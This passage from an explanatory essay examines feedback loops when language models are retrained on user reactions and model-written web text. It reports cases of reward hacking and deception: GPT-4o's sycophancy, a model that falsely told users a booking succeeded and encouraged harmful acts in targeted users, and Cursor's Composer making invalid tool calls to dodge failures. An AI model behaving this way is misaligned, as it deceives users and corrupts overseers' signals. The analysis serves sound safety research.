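The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including ones to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that OpenAI's teams traced it to overweighting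 exchanges that users had liked. None of these accounts includes a test of the effect of the thumbs data alone.

Before the launch, OpenAI had compared several candidates in A/B tests. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Its offline tests also looked good, but none of OpenAI's launch checks measured sycophancy. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the model felt off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well.

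Complaints began at once. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B tests could not reveal the fault because they relied on much the same signal as the training. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a bad business plan, and 300 would give an honest answer a thumbs-up while 500 would give one to a flattering answer. Training on thumbs-up ratings makes flattery more common, and an A/B test that counts those ratings then shows an improvement of 20 percentage points. A larger test would only measure users' preference for flattery more precisely. To find the fault, OpenAI needed a judgement that did not depend on whether users liked the answers, which the tone team had provided. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests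 look good, and to include sycophancy tests in its launch checks.

This is stronger evidence of a bad reward than of a repeating loop. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from people using earlier versions of ChatGPT, so a deployed model's answers did help shape a successor. In a repeating loop, ratings of the sycophantic version would train another version to flatter even more, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

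OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version, which the company had just restored. Two sycophantic versions in a row would be consistent with a feedback loop, but also with two updates that shared the same flawed training method.

### Training for approval

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Meta that measured the effect of this kind of reward more clearly. The researchers trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave to predicted "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that users left on about one message in a thousand. They then tested each version live on at least a million prompts.

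| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores came from a separate reward model trained on expert annotators' preferences. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages in the training data that contained "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye after every message. Per 100,000 answers, it received about 28 more hearts than the baseline and wrote about 2,000 more goodbyes.

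Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. A company that judged chatbots by hearts alone would therefore have launched the version with the most goodbyes. But the experiment covers only one round of training, so it does not show what would have happened if the hearts given to that version had been used to train the next one.

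In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small open model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by other language models, which gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then retrained the model on these ratings before the next round.

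In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give the model bad ratings when it mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the model was telling users that the booking had gone through. In therapy-style chats, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted approval for them.

It learned this even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model picked out those users from clues in their background, such as signs of gullibility, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would see about two with the affected users.

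Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm. Mixing in safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but had little effect in the therapy chats, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another language model often helped more. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking.

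The researchers decided how users would react, just as Lum and Isaac decided how many extra crimes a patrol would record in Oakland. The experiment therefore shows what repeated training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would reward them.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta has documented the longest series of retrained chatbots in public use. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each public launch, Meta sampled users' conversations, asked annotators to compare possible replies, and trained new reward models, which it used to train the next version. It deployed eight versions this way between August 2024 and April 2025, and seven increased engagement in week-long A/B tests.

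Version 12 was the exception, as engagement among active users fell by 2.9% in the live test. A reward model had preferred its replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions, but only 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained the model too hard on a reward that was unreliable for such replies. They now aim for a preference rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

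Emoji use also spiked in versions 11 and 12, then fell after Meta changed its guidelines for annotators and its mix of training data. Nie and colleagues describe the process as self-correcting, but the correction depended on staff noticing the problem.

Another of their experiments suggests that habits can also pass between versions through the training prompts, each of which includes the earlier part of a conversation with a previous version of the model. The researchers removed emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so it could not reward them directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the model was copying the style of the earlier replies. That is plausible, but the reward model may also have favoured a chatty style that usually comes with emojis. Training on the same conversations with the emojis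 removed would have distinguished the two explanations.

Cleaning the data did help with overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown". After Meta removed many of them from the example answers and the training prompts, repetitive phrases in live conversations fell by 60%.

Nie and colleagues ran into the same problem with users' reactions as Han and colleagues had. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and farewells are common. Meta therefore used these reactions only to help choose example answers, not as a direct reward.

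Companies have a strong commercial reason to keep retraining on recent conversations. Nie and colleagues found that training on prompts from conversations with the latest version of the model, rather than with earlier versions, raised engagement among active users by 10.6%. But engagement is a poor measure of whether the model is getting better for its users, since flattery can also keep people talking. Meta did not report a comparison with a model trained without any of its users' conversations.

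### Coding assistants that retrain within hours

Programmers accept or reject a suggested edit almost immediately, so companies can retrain coding assistants much faster. GitHub has used new data and reinforcement learning in several updates to the Copilot model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Cursor, an AI code editor, updates its models several times a day.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the method in 2025. The Tab model suggests edits as people type and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In a simplified example of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

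$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore earns the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. With a more complex version of this reward, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users would have accepted about as many suggestions as before and seen far fewer unwanted ones.

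A rule like this can create the same persistent gap as a bank's cutoff if the model wrongly stops making a useful kind of suggestion. The training method relies on some randomness in the model's choices for exploration, but Jackson and colleagues do not report whether any such gaps formed.

Cursor found two feedback loops in Composer, its coding agent, which it can update from users' reactions as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes both.

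The first was a case of selective labels. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally threw out training examples in which the tool call was invalid. Suppose success earns one point, failure loses one, and Composer succeeds at a hard task 20% of the time. An attempt with valid tool calls then earns −0.6 points on average, but an attempt with an invalid call loses nothing because it never enters the training data. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

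In the second loop, Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made. A bad edit could lower the reward, but asking a question instead could not. Composer therefore asked more questions and made fewer edits, and nothing in the reward would have reversed the trend. Cursor noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and changed the reward. This is the closest any of these products came to a runaway loop, though Cursor's account does not include the number of tasks affected.

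Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such faults easier to catch, because people who need working code will notice when they don't get it. They acknowledge that this depends on the reward capturing what users need. GPT-4o's users gave high ratings to the faulty behaviour itself. Code offers a better check, because Cursor can see whether an edit is still in the project later. In an A/B test, Cursor's retraining increased the share of edits that survived by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

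### Applying the four links

Frontier language models have clearly learned from their predecessors' answers and from users' reactions to those answers. There is much less evidence about whether repeated training made a fault worse, and about how large the fault was when measured independently.

| Case | Did the model's outputs alter the record? | Did that record train a later version? | Did retraining push further the same way? | Did anyone measure the error independently? |
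|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | Yes, during training | Yes | Probably, but not isolated | Only by counting words |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Only through expert impressions |
| Meta's heart reactions | Yes | Yes, once | Not tested | Partly, with a separate helpfulness score |
| Simulated users | Yes | Yes, repeatedly | Yes | Yes, within the simulation |
| Meta's characters | Yes | Yes, repeatedly | Possibly, for emojis | No |
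| Cursor Tab | Yes | Yes, every few hours | Not reported | No |
| Cursor Composer | Yes | Yes, every few hours | Yes, until staff changed the reward | No published figures |

A company could fill in the third column by training two successors from the same starting point, one with the data its deployed model had influenced and one without. This could be affordable for a large developer, since each of Han and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs took one to two days on 256 processors.

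## Which remedies carry over to retraining frontier models?

Keeping human-written text in the training data is by far the most tested remedy for language models. Developers gather much of their initial training text from the web, where a growing share of pages contain text that a language model wrote or edited.

### Training on a predecessor's output

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, models lose information about rare cases. In late collapse, their output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

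Researchers fine-tuned a small Meta model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text and had it write a replacement for the whole dataset. The next model learned only from that replacement, and they repeated the process for nine generations. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, started at about 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points. Asked to continue a passage about medieval church towers, the last model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

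When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. But those models made twice as many passes over the data, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

Rare facts disappear first because of chance. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a million, and a model that copies these frequencies perfectly writes a million new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. If the next model is trained only on those documents, the fact is permanently lost.

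### Why it matters whether old data stay

Old web data remain available when developers train a new model, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested both replacing the old data with model-generated data and adding the new data to the old. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, and each generation of models generated as many new stories as the original dataset held. Test error rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

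The extra data alone did not produce this result. Models trained on equally large sets of model-written stories, with none of the originals, still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tested original data rather than human-written data.

A short calculation shows why the two results differ. Suppose each model learns a single number, such as the average sentence length, and that one batch of data measures it with an error of variance $v$. With replacement, the second model inherits the first model's error and adds its own, so the variance grows by $v$ every generation. With accumulation, the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives. Its error shrinks by the same factor, and its variance by the square of that factor. After $n$ generations, the variances are

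$$\text{replace: } nv \qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: } v\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v \approx 1.64\,v$$

After ten generations, replacement gives $10v$ and accumulation gives $1.55v$. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the accumulation result for linear regression, building on Dohmatob and colleagues' proof for replacement.

The same formula also implies that the first batch's error never shrinks, whereas ten batches of real data would have cut the variance to $0.1v$. Accumulation stops the error from growing, but it leaves something like a persistent gap, because no amount of model-written text can correct the first model's mistakes. In a further test on images of faces, however, error still rose slowly with accumulated data, and the generated faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

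### When does the loop amplify a bias?

The web also keeps gaining new human text, which the calculation above leaves out. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a dataset that grows each round by $m$ examples from people and $k$ from the current model. If a model's output is never more than $\delta$ more biased than its training data, and this error does not grow as the dataset does, they prove that

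$$\text{total bias amplification} \le \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The limit is $2\delta$ if models supply half of the new examples and $5\delta$ if they supply 80%. The loop can therefore be stable, as long as people keep contributing examples and each model copies its data faithfully.

How faithfully a model reproduces the proportions in its training data depends partly on how it chooses its output. Suppose two-thirds of the healthcare workers in a set of indistinguishable photos are nurses and the rest are doctors. A model that always gives the most likely label will call them all nurses, and the next dataset will contain too many nurses. If the model instead draws labels at random, using the probabilities it has learned, the share of nurses will stay at two-thirds.

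Taori and Hashimoto found the same contrast in text. They retrained the small language model GPT-2 for 13 rounds, with the model writing 80% of the new examples, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. With random sampling, the average number of quotation marks per output rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeds the formula's limit.

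Shumailov and colleagues also used beam search, which may explain part of the collapse they saw. It can't explain all of it, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues sampled at random and still found that replacement made models worse.

Retraining is unlikely to be stable when the first model's error is large. In a photo-labelling test, women made up about 70% of the people in some image categories, but the first model labelled 90% as female. After 16 rounds of retraining, the share labelled female was 97% when models supplied most of the new labels and 95% when they supplied half.

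### How much danger is there for frontier models?

Researchers disagree about collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any rise in error to the loss of all variety. When one graph showed error doubling and then levelling off, one research group called it collapse and another took it as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

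Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic failure in models trained on accumulated web data, partly because frontier developers already hold large collections of older human text. They do expect some rare data to disappear, but can't predict how much. Schaeffer also helped lead the accumulation study, so the two papers are not independent. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out that a developer trains one series of models, so results averaged over many series give it little information about its own.

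Theory and experiment seem to conflict on how much model-written text is safe to train on. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, estimate the maximum amount that is safe to mix with real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its data grow. Yet Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models at Meta and found that some synthetic text helps. On large datasets, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster.

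The kind of text mattered. A mix with two-thirds model-written textbooks did worse than web text alone. Rephrasing starts from a web page, so it probably keeps more of the original variety than writing a textbook from an outline does. Kang and colleagues tested only models of up to 3 billion parameters and only one round of training, so their results don't show what several generations of rephrasing would do.

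*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the same conclusion for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. It measured how much synthetic data developers could add before success fell 5% below the level reached by training on real data alone. The model's own attempts were the least useful addition. The limit was about 1.4 synthetic examples per real one for action sequences sampled from the model itself, compared with 3.4 for synthetic tasks and 9.4 for synthetic environments.

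Average scores can also hide the damage. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that accumulated synthetic data can improve a model's strong skills while making its weak ones worse. Similarly, a lender's model keeps learning about the applicants it already approves.

### How much of the web do models write?

The most careful estimate of how much of the web contains AI text comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. In August 2026, about 24% of pages with enough text to analyse contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

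| Type of page | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |
| Most widely linked sites | 11.6% |
| Least widely linked sites | 27.5% |

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, reported a much lower figure, 10% of English pages in July 2026. Both groups used the same archive and main detector. The gap probably reflects differences in what they counted as AI text and which pages they included, and Visokay and colleagues' correction for detector errors.

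The estimates for new pages are closer together. Bestvater and colleagues at Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's launch, although Pew notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date. FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026) quotes a study's estimate of roughly 35% of new websites by mid-2025.

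If models write 35% of new text, Taori and Hashimoto's formula limits amplification to about 1.5 times the initial error. This is a rough inference because the estimates of that share count pages rather than words, and developers filter what they collect. The formula also assumes people keep writing as they did before. If they pick up habits from chatbots, even the text they write without a model will carry some of the models' influence.

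### What tracing and filtering miss

A developer could try to remove model-written text before training. The most reliable way to identify this text is to watermark it when the model writes it. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers watermarked the company's online translations to keep them out of its translation model's training data. Watermarking works only for text from developers who use it and share the means of detecting it. For this reason, Shumailov and colleagues suggest that developers coordinate, but they say it is unclear how anyone could track model-written text at scale.

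Without a mark, the developer has to guess from the text itself whether AI wrote it. On one multilingual test, a detector called Binoculars caught only 15% of AI-generated text in languages other than English. Filtering the non-English web with it would reduce the AI share from 17% to about 15%. Visokay and colleagues used a different detector for those pages, but they warn that every detector has blind spots.

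General quality filters don't solve the problem either. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracked pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of nonsense generated by a simple word-chaining program. One page, which included the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch", got into FineWeb, a public training dataset. FineWeb's language filter rated the page as English with 98.5% confidence. The full set of filters kept about 3% of the maze pages the researchers tested. Fluent text from a language model would presumably pass much more often, though the experiment didn't test that.

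Filtering can also remove too much. In a small experiment, *SynthSentry* (2026) found no loss of accuracy from AI text in the training data, so filtering could not help there, but it did risk discarding good text. Favouring .edu and .gov pages would avoid most AI text, but it would also drop many small sites, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder's page, that may be among the few places where a rare fact appears.

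Filtering text by its quality may work better than filtering it by who wrote it. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on their own output for ten generations, replacing the data each time. Without filtering, a score for how consistently sentence structure matched meaning rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping the best 70% of passages, as judged by a separate model on tasks such as answering questions from the passage, prevented the decline, while keeping a random 70% did not.

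That result also shows what random selection can't do. A random sample of a model's own output still comes entirely from the model.

### Remedies from lending, inspections and medicine

The other remedies come from systems that make decisions about people or rank items, and each works only under certain conditions. The last column shows what developers or researchers have tried on language models and what is still inference.

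| Remedy | Condition | Does frontier retraining meet it? | Evidence for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Answers vary, and someone can judge them reliably | Answers vary, but reliable judgement is available only for some tasks | Developers use random variation in training; its value for repairing user data is inference |
| Logged probabilities | Known propensities and overlap | Yes for single tokens, rarely for whole answers | Common within reinforcement learning; correcting old user logs is inference |
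| Random reference sample | The model selects neither the prompts nor the ratings | Possible, at a cost | Meta has used separate test prompts and expert ratings, though not a full random sample |
| Holdout population | People or models outside the deployed model's influence | Feasible for models, very hard for people | Meta has compared models trained with and without one kind of user reaction |

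### Exploration: varied answers, but who judges them?

A chatbot already explores to some extent, because it usually draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the likely candidates. Cursor's training method for code suggestions relies on this randomness. But if earlier training has made honest criticism rare, random draws will seldom produce it. A developer who wants data on honest criticism then has to elicit it deliberately, for example by sometimes using a different instruction or an older version of the model.

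Showing users more varied answers won't help if their ratings reward the wrong thing. In the GPT-4o case, exploration might have found more effective flattery. Exploration is more promising where answers can be checked without relying on user ratings, for example by testing whether a program runs. The agent results above also suggest trying new kinds of tasks before collecting more attempts at familiar ones. These are inferences, because none of the experiments described here compared successive chatbots trained on user reactions with and without deliberate exploration.

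Some answers are too dangerous to test on users. A developer can have experts judge unusual medical advice without showing it to a patient, which a bank can't do with a loan. They can tell whether the advice is sound, but not how a patient would have acted on it.

### Logged probabilities: easy for a token, hard for an answer

A language model calculates the probability of every token it might write, so a developer can record propensities more easily than most banks or hospitals could. Reinforcement learning already uses them. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with proximal policy optimization, which compares each token's probability under the updated model with its probability under the version that wrote it, and limits how much a large change can affect training.

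That method mainly handles answers that a recent version of the model wrote during training. Correcting a log of conversations from months ago is much harder, because the weights multiply over an answer's tokens, as they do over the songs in a session. If the new model gives each token in a 500-token answer a probability 1% higher than the old model did, the answer gets a weight of about 145. If the difference is 2%, the weight is about 20,000. Limiting the weights for single tokens keeps training stable but doesn't fully correct the imbalance.

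Overlap can fail too. Many systems drop the least likely tokens before sampling, so some answers have no chance of appearing. Others are so unlikely that no log will contain them.

A developer could avoid the long product by randomising a larger choice, such as which instruction the chatbot follows. If the chatbot is randomly given a frank instruction in 10% of conversations and a friendly one in the rest, and the developer logs which it received, the propensity is 10% or 90%, however long the answer is. This would allow a fair comparison of the two instructions, though not of every possible answer. The same calculation worked for Bing's ads and Yahoo's news page, but that it would also work for chatbot retraining is an inference.

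### Random reference samples: the prompts matter as well as the ratings

A random sample of applicants is enough for a lender, but a chatbot developer needs prompts that represent what people want and ratings that don't come only from satisfied users.

A random draw from last month's conversations only partly meets the first condition. People who found the chatbot useless for tax questions may have stopped asking it about taxes, much as non-native speakers gave up on the voice assistant in Pagan and colleagues' example. To learn about the missing questions, the developer would have to ask a random group of people, including people who don't use the chatbot, what they need help with.

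Meta's experience supports using a separate set of test prompts, because version 12 of its characters did badly on Meta's internal set. But Meta did not describe that set as a random sample, and the judge was a model that might have shared the same faults.

Human ratings are affordable at this scale. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) budgeted about $13,000 for 10,000 human-labelled examples. With that many ratings, a developer could estimate how often a fault occurs to within about half a percentage point, if it affects 5% of answers. Experts in law or medicine would cost far more. Raters can also like flattery as much as users do, and the developer would have to prevent them from asking a chatbot for the answer.

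### Holdouts: leave out people, or leave out their data?

Excluding some users' conversations from training is simple, but it doesn't create the kind of holdout that a hospital needs, because those users still talk to the deployed model and its answers affect what they write and how they react. Their data are useful for checking whether a new version does well only on the conversations it learned from. A random group would be better for this than people who opt out of data collection, who may differ from other users.

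A true holdout population would have to live without the chatbot's influence. That might be possible for a new feature over a few months, but it's hardly possible for general use, because people in it could switch to another company's chatbot and would still read web pages that models wrote.

Training a control model without the deployment records is more practical. Meta's experiment with heart reactions did this for one signal by giving the hearts no weight in one version. Repeating the comparison over several successive model versions would show whether a fault grows, but the control would have to stay free of deployment data throughout.

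For the initial training stage, the closest equivalent is an archive of text from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues used web pages from that period to work out how often their detectors wrongly flagged human writing. Such an archive is good for checking whether a new model has lost rare facts or styles, but it contains nothing about later events. Training a second frontier model from scratch without recent web text would be very expensive, so developers would probably have to compare smaller models and assume that the results hold for larger ones.

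### Are language models too different?

There is a good case that the comparison with banks and hospitals is misleading. Unlike a bank, which can't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, a language-model developer can return to an old prompt, generate a hundred other answers and have people judge them. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer without any users. Missing records cause much trouble in lending, but for these tasks the developer could create most of them.

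Another difference is that human writing remains on the web when models write too, but as a smaller share of the total. Developers can keep the older text and give it more weight. They also select and improve synthetic text, whereas simulations of collapse mostly train models on whatever their predecessors produced. The synthetic text on the web comes from several companies' models, so no model learns only from its own output, although models trained on similar data may share many of the same errors.

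These are strong objections to treating model collapse as a larger version of the bank's problem, but they are weaker for post-training on users' reactions. Judges can say which of two replies to a grieving person reads better, but not which would have helped over the following year. A thumbs-up doesn't show that either, because it applies only to the reply the person saw.
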